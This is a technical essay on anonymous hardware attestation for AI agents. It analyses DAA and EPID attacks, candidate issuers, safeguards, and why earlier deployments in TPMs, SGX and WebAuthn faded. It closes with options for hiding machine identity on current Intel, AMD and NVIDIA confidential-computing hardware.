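A blind join can also be weaker than it looks. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) isolate a program in a protected area of memory called an enclave, and processors with SGX enrol in EPID through a blind join. The processor picks f at random, but then encrypts it and uploads the result to Intel as a backup (Swami, 2017, *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient*).

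The encryption key depends on two root keys in the processor. Intel keeps a copy of one, the root provisioning key, to recognise genuine processors. Intel says it doesn't keep the other, the root seal key. If it had both, it could decrypt the backup and run the test above.

Swami writes that it isn't clear whether the processor generates the root seal key or receives it from outside, and that one should therefore assume Intel knows every platform's EPID private key. Intel has since stated that it generates root seal keys randomly, burns them into the processor and then removes all traces of them from its systems. This suggests that Intel's systems held each key for a time. Swami's assumption is sensible for a deployer with a lot to lose, though it doesn't show that Intel can decrypt anything. The privacy of the blind join depends on Intel's promise to delete the key, and outsiders can't verify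 the deletion.

Swami also objects that the join identifies the processor to Intel. This objection is weaker because a DAA issuer normally learns which chip it is enrolling, though Swami thinks SGX could support an anonymous join.

The fix is to let the chip generate its secret, enrol it through a blind join and make no backup that the issuer could open. If a key is lost, the deployer then only has to enrol again. The scheme by Camenisch and colleagues would give further protection. The host adds its own share to the secret, so a factory's copy of the chip's share wouldn't be enough to recognise a signature.

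### Shared basenames and hidden marks

Smyth and colleagues found a different route in the original RSA scheme. At enrolment, a machine sends the issuer a pseudonym based on the issuer's basename, which lets the issuer reject stolen secrets and limit how often one chip enrols. The machine computes it exactly as it later computes a pseudonym for a service. That leads to the following attack:

1. The issuer and a service choose the same basename.
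2. The machine enrols. The issuer sees its endorsement key and the pseudonym ζ^f, where ζ is a hash of the basename.
3. The machine visits the service and makes a linkable signature. The shared basename gives the same ζ, so the service also receives ζ^f.
4. The issuer and the service compare pseudonyms, and the match reveals which chip made the visit.

This can happen without a conspiracy, because a company that both enrols its customers' machines and serves them has good reason to use one basename for both. If the endorsement key travels unencrypted at enrolment, an eavesdropper who sees both exchanges can also make the match. Encrypting enrolment stops the eavesdropper but not the issuer and the service. Signatures with a random base can't be matched this way.

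The repair is a small change to the host's software alone, so existing chips can benefit. The host puts a 0 in front of the basename before hashing it at enrolment and a 1 when signing, so the same basename gives unrelated values of ζ. ProVerif, a program that automatically searches for attacks on protocols, found the attack on the original scheme in 39 seconds and verified the repaired one in 26. Smyth and colleagues caution that their model treats the underlying cryptography as perfect, so the result covers the protocol's logic but not weaknesses in the cryptography itself.

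The elliptic-curve join described earlier gives the issuer g₁^f instead of a pseudonym, so this attack doesn't apply directly. It would apply if an issuer asked for a pseudonym at enrolment to catch duplicates. Smyth and colleagues suggest building each basename from details such as the application, the verifier's identity, the start and expiry dates and the purpose of the operation. Since enrolling and signing are different purposes, a host that follows this advice would never use the same basename for both.

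The original RSA scheme also has to stop an issuer from marking credentials. A host disguises its credential by multiplying it by a random element of a particular group. A dishonest issuer could include a factor from outside that group, which would survive every disguise and let the issuer test signatures for the mark. The scheme therefore requires the issuer to prove that the credential lies within the group, and the host to check the proof. Someone also has to check that the issuer formed its public key correctly, though one person can do this for all users.

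In the elliptic-curve scheme, the host's two pairing equations serve the same purpose, as long as the host also checks that every point belongs to the right group. If a host skipped these checks to save time, it would not notice a difference until someone used the mark.

### Comparing candidate issuers

Birkholz and colleagues allow the issuer to be either the manufacturer or a separate service. For AI agents, at least five kinds of organisation could plausibly serve as the issuer.

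| Issuer | What it can check itself | What it already knows | Whom it may want to exclude | Reason to identify users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | That the chip is genuine | Endorsement keys and first buyers, perhaps chip secrets | Users of rival chips | Weak, unless a court or government demands it |
| Cloud provider | That the machine is in its data centre | Customer names, payments and network traffic | Rival clouds and private servers | Strong when it receives abuse complaints |
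| Model developer | That a hash belongs to one of its models | Its own customers, but few users of its open models | Users of rival or modified models | Strong if it suspects breaches of its licence |
| Government body | The deployer's legal identity | Company and tax records | Users of foreign chips and models | Strong for law enforcement |
| Independent consortium | That a chip maker certified the endorsement key | Its enrolment records | Users of non-members' products | Weak, unless its members want the data |

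The chip maker is the obvious choice of issuer for soundness, but choosing it concentrates trust in one company, which makes the chip, certifies it and perhaps generates its secret. That company would also be best placed to build a tampered chip of the kind Faonio and colleagues guard against, and to read what the chip leaks.

Chip makers have also acted as gatekeepers. Intel writes that anyone could implement an EPID issuer, but that the only one available is its wholly owned subsidiary, the Intel Key Generation Facility. According to Swami, another company's SGX enclave could start only with a token from Intel's own software, which checked a list signed by Intel. A similar list could shut out a competitor's agent. Intel later let third parties build their own SGX attestation infrastructure, and says one reason was that some organisations were reluctant to outsource trust decisions.

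A cloud provider learns little from enrolling a machine it already rents to a named customer. But if each provider runs its own issuer, every service can tell from the group public key which provider hosts the agent. A deployer with its own server might also have nowhere to enrol it.

Model developers seem the least suitable issuers. They depend on chip makers' certificates to recognise hardware, and enrolment can't show which model a machine will load later. They would also decide whether their competitors' customers may take part. A developer can publish the hashes of its models without being the issuer.

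Brickell and Li sketch a scheme with a government issuer for driving licences. A chip in the licence proves to a card reader that the licence is valid without revealing whose it is, and a restaurant can't tell that the same customer came back the next night. The licence does reveal which group it belongs to, and each agency would run several groups, so this still narrows down who the holder could be.

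Brickell and Li's example also shows how a government issuer might revoke credentials for different reasons. For hardware, they would revoke a key only after someone had extracted it, not because the device had been stolen or sold. A licence would stop working when the authorities suspended it. A government that issued credentials for agents could likewise withdraw them over a deployer's conduct, even if nothing was wrong with the hardware.

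A consortium can accept chips from several makers and has the least outside information to combine with its enrolment records, but it is hard to find someone to run it. Smyth and colleagues thought it uneconomic to set up an organisation just to hand out unique basenames, and Camenisch had similar doubts about privacy CAs. An issuer would do more valuable work, and services that need attestation could pay for it.

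A consortium that includes competing chip makers and relies on their endorsement certificates looks like the best issuer for agents. It adds another party that can forge credentials, but its members have reason to watch each other. Until such a consortium exists, a chip maker that offers a genuine blind join is probably the most realistic choice.

Finding software for an issuer is less of an obstacle than finding an organisation to run it. Intel's EPID development kit leaves out the issuer's functions, but Xaptum's library includes them. Birkholz and colleagues also list Ubitech's open-source DAA library for TPM 2.0 and describe its maturity as "production".

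### Safeguards

#### Logging group keys

An issuer could publish every group public key in a log that it can add to but not edit. Hosts and verifiers would then refuse any key not in the log. The technique is well tested, since web browsers already rely on similar logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. However, no known DAA issuer uses one.

A log would expose an issuer that gave every machine its own key. It wouldn't stop an issuer that logged a second key for a single target and described it as a routine replacement, because the log shows how many keys exist but not how many machines use each one. Leung and colleagues also consider having an outside authority certify every key directly. The authority could then refuse suspicious requests, but everyone would have to trust it not to certify too many keys.

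#### Enforcing a minimum group size

A machine needs a trustworthy count of the machines in its group. Leung and colleagues propose an auditor that collects one. After enrolling, each machine opens an encrypted connection to the auditor, proves that it holds its endorsement key and reports which group key the issuer used. The auditor publishes the total for each group key but not the endorsement keys. A deployer who sees that one group key covers 2,000 machines and another only ten might refuse to enrol under the second.

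The auditor learns the endorsement keys, which the system is meant to hide, but it can't connect them to the machines' later signatures. Leung and colleagues also describe a version in which machines report anonymously, each with a DAA signature under the auditor's fixed basename, so the auditor counts each secret only once. But the issuer can invent secrets, so to isolate one machine, it could send 1,999 reports from fake devices, and the auditor would announce a group of 2,000. The version with endorsement keys resists this attack unless the issuer can also get false keys certified, as a chip maker could.

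Both versions are proposals. A deployer that adopted either would also have to wait before using a new credential, because the first machine in any group has no others it could be mistaken for. A host could refuse to sign until the count reached, say, 1,000, which would also make it harder to match enrolment times to visits.

#### Auditing enrolment

An audit for soundness would check that every credential went to a real chip. The issuer's records can't prove this, because the issuer could have computed the chips' authentication tags itself. An auditor who wants proof therefore has to take part in the enrolment, for example by sending its own challenge to the chip.

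Even then, the auditor sees only the enrolments that the issuer chooses to show, and an issuer can create a fake credential without leaving a trace. The issuer could limit this risk by generating and keeping its secret keys in a tamper-resistant module that counts every credential it signs. The auditor could then compare that count with the number of endorsement keys enrolled. Certification authorities already keep their signing keys in such modules, but enforcing a count of DAA credentials would need special firmware.

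#### Hiding which issuer was used

With several issuers, deployers can avoid one they distrust, but their choice reveals information about them. For example, if only one small issuer serves universities, an attestation under its group key suggests that the agent belongs to a university. To hide the choice of issuer, the host could prove in zero knowledge that its credential verifies under one of the public keys on a list, without revealing which. The anonymity set would then include every machine with a credential from a listed issuer.

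Cryptographers have constructed a related tool, delegatable credentials, in which a root authority authorises other issuers and the user reveals only the root. No known attestation service for TPMs offers either method.

Hiding the issuer weakens soundness, because one careless issuer can let large numbers of fakes into every service and nobody can tell which issuer to remove from the accepted list. Services also can't count machines as reliably. In the original scheme, a chip's secret depends on the issuer's key, so a machine that enrols with three issuers has three unrelated pseudonyms under the same basename. A service that wants one pseudonym per machine would have to accept only one issuer, or require each chip to use the same secret with every issuer.

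#### Splitting the issuer's key

In threshold issuance, several organisations each hold a share of the issuer's secret key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to make a credential. With five organisations and a threshold of three, one corrupt member can't enrol a fake chip, and two members can go offline without stopping enrolment. Verifiers still use a single public key, so signatures don't reveal which members took part. A single member also can't create a special key for one target, provided hosts accept only the key the five generated together.

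This would suit a consortium of rivals, but it weakens privacy because each member that checks the chip learns its endorsement key, so more organisations hold enrolment records that could leak. It also doesn't protect against a chip maker that certifies endorsement keys for chips that don't exist, since every member will accept them. Cryptographers have built threshold issuance for anonymous credentials that aren't tied to a chip. No known DAA issuer uses it, and an implementer would have to adapt the join protocol so that the chip can authenticate to several organisations at once.

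## What happened to earlier deployments

Billions of devices already contain algorithms for anonymous attestation. On that basis, the survey *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) calls DAA in TPMs and EPID in Intel's SGX the biggest real-world uses of anonymous credential technology. But probably far fewer devices have ever used these algorithms to prove anything to an unfamiliar party.

DAA or a closely related scheme has had four chances at general use, in TPMs, Intel's processors, web login and the IETF's attestation architecture. Intel and the web login group explained why they dropped it. Nobody seems to have published why its use declined in TPMs or why the IETF draft stalled, so explanations of those two are guesswork.

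### TPMs had the algorithm but no issuer

In July 2016, twelve years after DAA's publication, Perlman (2016), in *Is DAA (direct anonymous attestion) being used?*, asked a cryptography mailing list for examples. She knew of two deployed uses of TPMs, BitLocker's Windows disk encryption and smart card emulation, and neither used DAA. Moffat (2016) replied that the cloud software OpenStack Nova could use TPM attestation when deciding where to place virtual machines, but wasn't sure whether this was DAA. Replies on a mailing list can't establish how widely DAA was used, but no better evidence of use has emerged since.

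No public DAA issuer for TPMs is known either, although a company could have run a private one. Without an issuer, verifiers have no group public key, so they can't check the signatures of a chip that supports DAA.

The gap probably exists because nobody had a reason to go first. Services had no anonymous signatures to accept, so owners had no reason to enrol their chips, and an issuer would have had no customers. Developers also got little help. A tutorial by tpm2-software (2020) mentions that TPMs offer elliptic-curve DAA but doesn't cover it. Enrolment time doesn't explain the gap, since joining took about 820 milliseconds plus the issuer's own time in the vehicle prototype, and a chip has to join only once.

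#### What Windows does

Windows uses something very close to the privacy CA that DAA was supposed to replace. An answer on Microsoft's question-and-answer site describes the steps:

1. Windows obtains the certificate for the TPM's endorsement key. If the TPM is Intel firmware, this means contacting an Intel server.
2. Windows creates an attestation key.
3. Microsoft's cloud certification authority establishes that it is dealing with a real TPM, then certifies the attestation key.

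An attestation service then checks the measurements and the attestation key's certificate, according to Microsoft's *Zero Trust and Windows device health*. A company can use the result to decide whether an employee's laptop may open its files.

Camenisch had wondered who would run a privacy CA. Microsoft had a good reason to, since it sells device management to companies that want to know which laptop failed a check, and anonymity would make that harder. Microsoft's *Key Attestation* even describes a mode in which an administrator adds each chip's key individually to a list of approved keys.

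Microsoft is still developing this system. Patch My PC found in *Why Intune devices became noncompliant after the July Windows update* that a 2026 update made Windows collect more information about endorsement keys and check whether to move to a newer type of attestation certificate.

#### From required to optional

DAA support reached real machines. For example, strongSwan's *Trusted Platform Module 2.0* lists elliptic-curve DAA among the capabilities of an Intel firmware TPM. But chip makers no longer have to support DAA.

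The Trusted Computing Group's PC profile specifies what a PC's TPM must support. Version 1.05 made the DAA algorithm, its 256-bit curve and the Commit command optional. Dasharo's *Compliance with specification* dates that version to 4 September 2020. A year later, the group also made DAA an optional package in its security certification requirements, according to the change history in its *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025).

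The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a release candidate for version 1.07, keeps all three optional while making post-quantum signatures mandatory. The group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026), which corrects the published version, doesn't change this. The profile doesn't mark DAA as "deprecated", its label for algorithms that may disappear. Vendors can still support DAA, but a chip without it also complies.

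The group gives no reason for the change. The obvious explanation is lack of use. Storage space may also have mattered, since version 1.05 required longer RSA keys, which, according to the profile, leave less room for stored objects and take longer to generate.

Anyone who wants to run agents on TPM-based DAA therefore needs to find an issuer before buying hardware. The purchase order should then specify the algorithm, the curve and the command, because compliance with the PC profile guarantees none of them.

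### Intel ran an issuer, then closed the verifier

In 1999 Intel gave the Pentium III a serial number that software could read, and after protests from privacy advocates it left the feature out of later processors. EPID was an attempt to get the benefits of such a number without making machines trackable. Intel began putting EPID in its chipsets in 2008, and at a 2016 security conference it said it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys.

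Intel generated keys itself and could put them in chips at the factory, so EPID had the issuer that the TPM lacked. It also had commercial uses. Film companies could use it to check that a PC would protect streamed video, and payment terminals could use it to prove they were genuine when first switched on. However, the number of keys shipped is weak evidence of how many devices used EPID for these purposes.

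#### How EPID worked in SGX

SGX's version of EPID relied on several enclaves that Intel wrote and signed. Swami's 2017 analysis reconstructs the enrolment:

1. A certification enclave derives a permanent platform identifier from a key that Intel put in the processor. It encrypts the identifier and sends it to Intel's server.
2. The server sends back a group public key and a fresh random number.
3. A provisioning enclave picks the EPID secret and prepares a blinded join request. The certification enclave signs the request with another key derived from the one in the processor, which shows that the request came from real hardware.
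4. The server returns a credential. The provisioning enclave checks it and saves it to disk with the secret, encrypted so that only Intel's enclaves can read them.

After that, an application could attest itself. Its enclave had the processor create a report containing a hash of the enclave's initial memory, the identity of the enclave's signer and 64 bytes chosen by the application. The processor authenticated the report with a key that only the intended recipient, Intel's quoting enclave on the same machine, could derive. The quoting enclave checked the report and signed it with the EPID secret.

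This was close to what an agent needs. The 64 bytes could hold a hash of the connection's public key, so one signature could cover the hardware, the measured software and the connection.

The quoting enclave then encrypted the signature so that only Intel could read it. A service that received a quote therefore had to send it to Intel's online attestation service and wait for an answer. EPID doesn't require this step, and by adding it Intel brought back the always-online third party that DAA had removed.

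#### Swami's criticism of the anonymity

Intel offered signatures with a named base, which a service could link, and signatures with a random base, which were supposed to be unlinkable. Swami wrote that an SGX platform never has unlinkable signatures, because the first 128 bits of the base were always the service provider's ID. This seems too strong. If the remaining bits are random, hashing the whole string gives an unrelated point each time, so nobody can match the pseudonyms from two visits to one service. The fixed part does reveal which service asked for the attestation, and Intel could use it to count how often each service dealt with SGX processors.

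Swami's objection to the encryption is more serious. A service had to believe whatever Intel told it about a signature. If Intel lied, or a government forced it to, a fake enclave could intercept a connection and pass as genuine. Swami also concluded that the encryption destroys the signer's anonymity, but encryption alone doesn't do this, because a decrypted signature still shows only that some member of the group signed. However, Intel received every signature together with the service's ID, and it could trace them all if it could open its encrypted backups of the processors' secrets. So EPID may well have hidden processors' identities from the services they connected to, but not necessarily from Intel.

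#### Problems that come with software signers

Swami's paper was more favourable about the enclaves themselves, finding Intel's secure by its criteria. Two of the attacks it considered are relevant to anyone who moves an anonymous signer from a dedicated chip to an enclave or a confidential virtual machine.

In one attack, whoever controls the operating system interrupts the enclave just after it has committed to its random number r, then calls it again with a different message. A carelessly written enclave would answer both challenges with the same r, which would reveal its secret. Swami advises designers to allow as few parallel threads as they can.

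The other attack was possible under a cloud company's plan to move customers' keys into an enclave. The customer's software would first ask the enclave to attest itself, then send commands such as "generate a key". Nothing tied the commands to the attestation, so a dishonest host could pass the attestation request to the real enclave and then run the commands in ordinary software, where it could copy the keys. An agent that attests when it connects and then accepts requests over a channel not bound to that attestation would have the same vulnerability.

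#### Why Intel dropped it

Intel first dropped EPID from its main server line, which from the third generation of Xeon Scalable processors supported only attestation based on ECDSA, an ordinary signature algorithm. Intel says the main reason was that data-centre customers had already moved to ECDSA, which gave them more control and made them less dependent on Intel's infrastructure. Consumer processors with SGX and the smaller Xeon E chips continued to support EPID.

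Intel shut down the EPID attestation service, including every version of its API, on 2 April 2025. In its notice, Intel explained that many of the products that used the service had passed the end of their servicing lifetimes and that newer products worked only with ECDSA.

Neither explanation mentions Swami's criticism or any weakness in the cryptography. Intel also doesn't say that customers had no use for anonymity, though their willingness to give it up suggests as much. That wouldn't be surprising, since a company that rents a server usually attests its own software to itself or to a partner that knows who it is.

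An agent's deployer, by contrast, wants to hide its identity from the service the agent visits. Intel's experience therefore isn't strong evidence that deployers would turn down anonymous attestation, though it is better evidence that deployers and services would dislike depending on one company to check every signature.

Only Intel could decrypt the signatures, so after the closure even a working processor could no longer use them to prove anything. An agent system can avoid this by publishing its group public keys and letting services verify signatures themselves. If the issuer then closes, new machines can't enrol, but existing credentials don't stop working immediately.

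### WebAuthn removed a feature nobody had built

Web Authentication (WebAuthn) is a web standard for logging in with security keys and passkeys. When someone registers a security key, the website can request proof of the key's model. This form of attestation carries the same privacy risk, because websites could recognise one person across all their accounts if each security key had its own attestation key.

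The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO ECDAA Algorithm* (2022) explains why the Alliance wanted DAA. FIDO's basic method gives a batch of identical devices the same attestation key, so one stolen key compromises the whole batch. The Alliance also had the usual objections to a privacy CA. With DAA, a device would make an anonymous signature only when its owner registers at a new site, not during ordinary logins.

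The Alliance had also solved the issuer problem, at least in theory. Each manufacturer could choose its own issuer and enrol devices on the production line, without maintaining an online service. So the best explanation for the TPM's case doesn't explain this one very well.

#### The 2018 criticism

In August 2018, the security firm Paragon Initiative Enterprises (2018) urged developers not to implement the Alliance's scheme yet. It had three main complaints:

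- **Uncompressed points.** The specification sends both coordinates of each curve point. An attacker can send a pair that isn't on the curve and may learn the secret from the reply, unless the recipient checks. Sending one coordinate and a sign would largely avoid the problem.
- **Random numbers.** Signing needs fresh random numbers, and the specification's definition of its random function didn't require a cryptographically secure generator. Sony had lost a PlayStation signing key by reusing such a number.
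- **The curve.** The 256-bit pairing curve offers about 96 bits of security instead of 128.

The complaint about the curve was correct, and the Alliance now gives the same estimate. The complaint about points arose partly from where the check was documented. Paragon added in a September note that the Alliance did require the check, but in its certification documents, and that a patent on compression had expired only that August. The 2022 specification still uses uncompressed points, though its enrolment steps have both sides check the points they receive.

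Paragon correctly warned about bad random numbers, but one of its suggested fixes would have exposed the device's secret f. It proposed replacing each random number r with a hash of a public constant and the message. The verifier knows both, so it could compute r and solve the response s = r + v·f for f. Safe ways of deriving r from the message also include a secret key in the hash. For DAA, the hash would need to include the randomised credential as well, because otherwise signing the same message twice would reuse r with a different challenge.

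Paragon's September note also says that its list described "design grievances" and not critical vulnerabilities, and that the scheme was not doomed.

#### The removal

On 28 April 2020, de Water (2020) asked the WebAuthn working group in *Remove ECDAA?* whether to remove ECDAA. He had found no support for it in the source code of Chromium or Firefox, and no sign of it in the Alliance's metadata service, which lists security keys and their capabilities. The latest public specification he could find predated Paragon's criticism and so couldn't have addressed it.

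Jones (2020) pointed out the next day that the group had already decided not to register an identifier for the algorithm. Without one, a browser and a website had no standard way to indicate which algorithm a signature used, and the feature was, in his words, "already unusable". *Remove mentions of ECDAA* (Langley, 2020) deleted the feature from the standard four weeks later, on 27 May.

The discussion clearly documents one cause, the absence of implementations. The order of events doesn't support blaming Paragon for that absence, because Paragon itself reported in 2018, citing someone familiar with the Alliance, that the Alliance had not yet implemented the scheme. Paragon's criticism may still have discouraged anyone who was thinking of starting. A likelier underlying reason is that shared batch keys gave users enough privacy for much less work, though nobody in the discussion said so.

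The FIDO Alliance published its revised specification in May 2022, two years after WebAuthn had dropped DAA. *Scrappy* (2023), a research design that uses DAA to limit how often a device can contact a service, still cited the specification as allowing future FIDO devices to use DAA. It also named EPID in SGX as an alternative, although Intel had already left EPID out of its newest servers. A specification can stay in print after plans to implement it have been dropped, so anyone choosing components for an agent should look for a working signer and a working verifier.

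### The IETF draft supplies roles but no product

The IETF's attestation architecture has no issuer role. Its roles include a verifier, a relying party, an attester, which produces the evidence, and an endorser, which vouches for the attester's hardware. The draft by Birkholz and colleagues gives the issuer different roles at different times.

| Role | When the machine enrols | When the agent signs |
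|---|---|---|
| Attester | The agent's machine | The agent's machine |
| Endorser | Chip maker | Issuer |
| Verifier | Issuer | The service's verifier |
| Relying party | Issuer | The service |

At enrolment, the issuer acts as a verifier when it examines the machine's evidence and as a relying party when it decides whether to grant a credential. When the agent later contacts a service, the issuer vouches for the group public key, as a chip maker would normally vouch for a single device.

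For a service, the important change is in the endorser's row. The service no longer receives the chip maker's endorsement directly and relies instead on an issuer that did. If the issuer accepts a chip maker that the service wouldn't, the signature won't reveal this unless the issuer keeps separate groups for different chip makers.

The draft defines one new message, the credential request, which a machine sends to ask to enrol. It doesn't define a format that two companies' products could exchange, and its intended status is informational, so publication would not make it a binding standard. It also doesn't resolve the case where a machine's evidence is unique, which is likely to arise with agents. For that case, it suggests another technique, such as property-based attestation, in which the machine proves that its configuration has a required property without showing the configuration.

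The draft's "production" label for Ubitech's DAA library may describe the code fairly, but it isn't evidence that anyone runs the library in a live service. The draft says that nobody checked the information contributors supplied, and the library's listed contact is one of the draft's five authors.

Work on the IETF draft *DAA for RATS* has been slow. An early version dates from December 2021. Revision 09 appeared on 2 March 2026, and the working group was holding its last call for comments when the draft expired on 3 September. No newer revision had appeared by late November.

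Birkholz and colleagues can revive the expired draft by posting a new revision. Every IETF draft expires after six months unless its authors update it. There is no public explanation for why this one lapsed. They may have run out of time, or they may be working through comments. A designer can use the draft's vocabulary now, but shouldn't plan on buying products that conform to it.

### Anonymous credentials that did find users

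Demand for anonymity has been strong enough to support other systems that don't depend on a TPM. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* lists several that people use, including Signal's private groups, Cloudflare's Privacy Pass, an anonymous credential service at Meta and the Dutch identity app Yivi.

Signal's system suggests one reason for the difference. Its credentials are privately verifiable, so only the organisation that issued them can check them. That would severely limit a general standard, but it made deployment much simpler. Signal could write the app and run both the issuer and the verifier without persuading a chip maker, a browser vendor or another service to adopt the system first. DAA in TPMs and WebAuthn needed several independent organisations to act at about the same time, and each could reasonably wait for the others.

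Anonymous attestation for agents could start in the same way. A large service that already receives many agent connections could enrol machines itself and accept their anonymous signatures, and other services could adopt its group public key later. Although the service would be both issuer and verifier, DAA should still hide which enrolled machine is connecting, under the same conditions as with a separate issuer. If the service ran a privacy CA instead, it could identify each machine that connected.

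## Hiding the machine on current confidential-computing hardware

An agent on rented hardware today probably runs in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, with its model on an NVIDIA GPU. All three vendors sign their attestation evidence with ordinary signature keys. With EPID retired, a deployer who wants anonymity has to add it to evidence that identifies the machine.

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA GPU |
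|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the hardware | Platform ID and certified key | Chip ID and chip-specific key | Device ID and device certificate |
| Identifies the virtual machine | Its measurements, if unusual | Report ID, plus unusual measurements | Nothing directly |
| Firmware detail | Version numbers for 16 components and more | Four firmware levels and build numbers | Driver and video BIOS versions |
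| Names the cloud provider | No, but a provider's own list of platform IDs would | Yes, with the provider-level key | No |
| What can be hidden | Nothing in the certificate | Chip ID, if the host agrees | Device details, if the service accepts a summary |

### Intel TDX

Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) is Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes how a server produces a quote. A quoting enclave creates an attestation key and signs the quote with it. A second enclave certifies that key with the server's provisioning certification key (PCK), for which Intel issues a certificate. Intel supports this ECDSA-based method on all its products with TDX.

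The certificate gives the machine away. Intel (2020) requires every PCK certificate to contain:

- the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), 16 bytes that are unique to the processor or server
- security version numbers for 16 components, the processor and the second enclave
- a six-byte code for the processor's family, model, stepping and platform type

Certificates for servers with several processors also contain a platform instance ID and some configuration settings, such as whether simultaneous multithreading is on.

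A firmware update gives the server a new PCK but leaves the PPID unchanged, so a service can recognise the machine after the update. Deleting the PPID from the certificate would break Intel's signature, and the public key would still identify the machine. Intel also defines a second 16-byte identifier unique to the platform, the QEID, so anyone filtering quotes would need to look for it too.

The owner of a server can reset its PPID, according to Rezabek and colleagues, but a customer who rents part of the server probably can't. Every quote made after a reset contains the same new PPID, so those quotes can still be linked to each other. The quote also has fields for the virtual machine's owner and the owner's configuration, which a deployer who wants to stay hidden should leave empty.

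### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. Its firmware can sign reports with either of two keys defined in AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025).

The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) is unique to one chip, and the firmware derives it from the current firmware level and secrets in the chip. AMD publishes a matching certificate through an online service, and IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* explains that each certificate covers one physical processor at one firmware level. A verifier that fetches the certificate has to send the chip's ID, so AMD can learn which chip it is checking. The agent can avoid this by sending the certificate with the report.

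The Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) belongs to a cloud provider:

1. The provider asks AMD for a VLEK for a particular machine and firmware level.
2. AMD computes the key from a secret seed that it keeps for that provider, and encrypts it so that only the chosen chip can read it.
3. The provider loads the encrypted key into the chip.

The chip's identity affects only the encryption. Machines with the same seed and firmware level therefore have the same signing key, and a VLEK signature can't show which of them signed. This is the crude remedy of putting one key in every chip, limited to a single provider. Anyone who extracts one VLEK can imitate all the machines that share it.

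The service also receives the provider's identity. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) includes an identifier for the cloud provider, and IETF's *CoRIM-SEV* (2024), a draft format for reference values, treats that identifier as the machine's group. A deployer with its own server can't use a VLEK unless it enrols with AMD as a provider.

#### What the host can mask

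The host has two masking switches that apply to the whole machine. One replaces the 64-byte chip ID with zeros. This helps with a VLEK but achieves little with a VCEK, because the verifier still needs the chip's own public key to check the signature. The other masks the chip key, but then the firmware leaves the report unsigned, so it is worthless as evidence. The virtual machine can't set either switch, but it can choose between the VCEK and the VLEK for each report unless the host has disabled the VCEK.

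Even with a VLEK and a masked chip ID, reports from the same virtual machine can be linked. The firmware gives each virtual machine a random 32-byte report ID that stays the same for the machine's lifetime, even if it moves to another server. Two services that compare reports can therefore see that the same virtual machine visited both. The cloud provider can also match the report ID to a customer, because the host can request its own report on any virtual machine it runs. A deployer could start a new virtual machine for every visit, but this would be far too slow and expensive for most agents.

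Several smaller fields can also identify the deployer:

- The host can write 32 bytes of its own at launch, and the firmware copies them into every report. A provider could put a customer number there.
- If the deployer signs its launch settings, the report contains a hash of the deployer's public key.
- The report gives the firmware level at launch as well as the current one. A virtual machine that has been running since before an update will report an unusual pair.

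### NVIDIA GPUs

A report from the processor does not cover the GPU that runs the model, so the GPU must supply its own evidence. Confident Security's *Open-Sourcing go-nvtrust* announces a library that collects this evidence from Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service checks this evidence and returns an overall token and a set of detached claims. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* specifies that the overall token contains a pass or fail result, the challenge and a digest of the detached claims. The detached claims contain the GPU's unique ID, its hardware model, its driver and video BIOS versions, and the status of its certificates. An agent can therefore show a service the overall token and withhold the detached claims. But a digest hides its contents only if nobody can guess them, so a designer should check that the claims include something unpredictable that the service doesn't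 already have.

NVIDIA still learns which GPU it is checking. The service runs in an attested enclave, but NVIDIA states in its privacy notice that it collects IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify the GPU. It says it deletes them when it no longer needs them.

Running your own verifier doesn't necessarily keep this information from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's guide to deploying the open-source verifier Trustee configures it to forward GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service. Even a verifier that checks the evidence locally may query NVIDIA to find out whether the GPU's certificate is still valid, a step that a developer lists in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* The query has to specify the certificate, so it also identifies the GPU.

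### A trusted verifier

The easiest way to restore anonymity is the passport model, in which the service sees only a trusted verifier's result:

1. The service sends the agent a fresh challenge.
2. The agent's virtual machine creates a key pair for the connection. It obtains a quote that contains a hash of the challenge and the public key, and collects the GPU's evidence.
3. It encrypts everything for the verifier and sends it.
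4. The verifier checks the signatures, certificates, firmware levels and measurements. It signs a result that says only that the machine passed, with the challenge, the public key and an expiry time a few minutes away.
5. The agent gives the result to the service, which checks the signature and confirms that the connection uses the key in the result.

The service can't link two visits, because the challenge and the key change each time. The verifier, though, learns which machine asked and when, much as a privacy CA does. It doesn't need the service's name, but the verifier and the service can match their records by comparing challenges.

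A blind signature would prevent that comparison. The verifier would issue its own challenge for the quote, then sign the service's challenge and the connection key without seeing them. This is safe only if the verifier has confirmed that the measured software never submits anyone else's key. Matching the times of the two events could still link them.

This route adds one exchange and a few ordinary signature checks, and it works on existing hardware. Intel's Trust Authority already does something similar. It verifies the TDX quote, forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and embeds NVIDIA's signed token in its own. Intel and NVIDIA therefore both see hardware identities, and a designer has to check which of those identities reach the service inside the combined token.

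*TrustMee* (2026) could make independent verifiers easier to run. The evidence comes with a signed program that can check it, so the verifier doesn't need its own code for each platform. TrustMee converts SEV-SNP and TDX evidence into one standard result format, which could also hide the processor's make if the verifier leaves out the claims that reveal it.

Anyone who steals the verifier's signing key can vouch for machines that don't exist. Services can then reject the key, and honest agents only have to request new results, whereas with DAA they would have to enrol again. But if someone steals the verifier's logs, the recorded visits can't be made anonymous again.

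### An attested enclave

A deployer that doesn't want any operator to see its quotes can send them to a verifier inside an enclave:

1. The enclave creates its keys and publishes a quote that contains their public halves. This quote may identify the enclave's machine, which does no harm if the enclave serves many agents.
2. The agent's virtual machine checks the enclave's quote before sending anything. Services check it before accepting any results.
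3. The virtual machine encrypts its own quote for the enclave and attaches the vendors' certificates.
4. The enclave checks the quote, signs a short result and erases the quote.
5. The agent gives the result to the service, as before.

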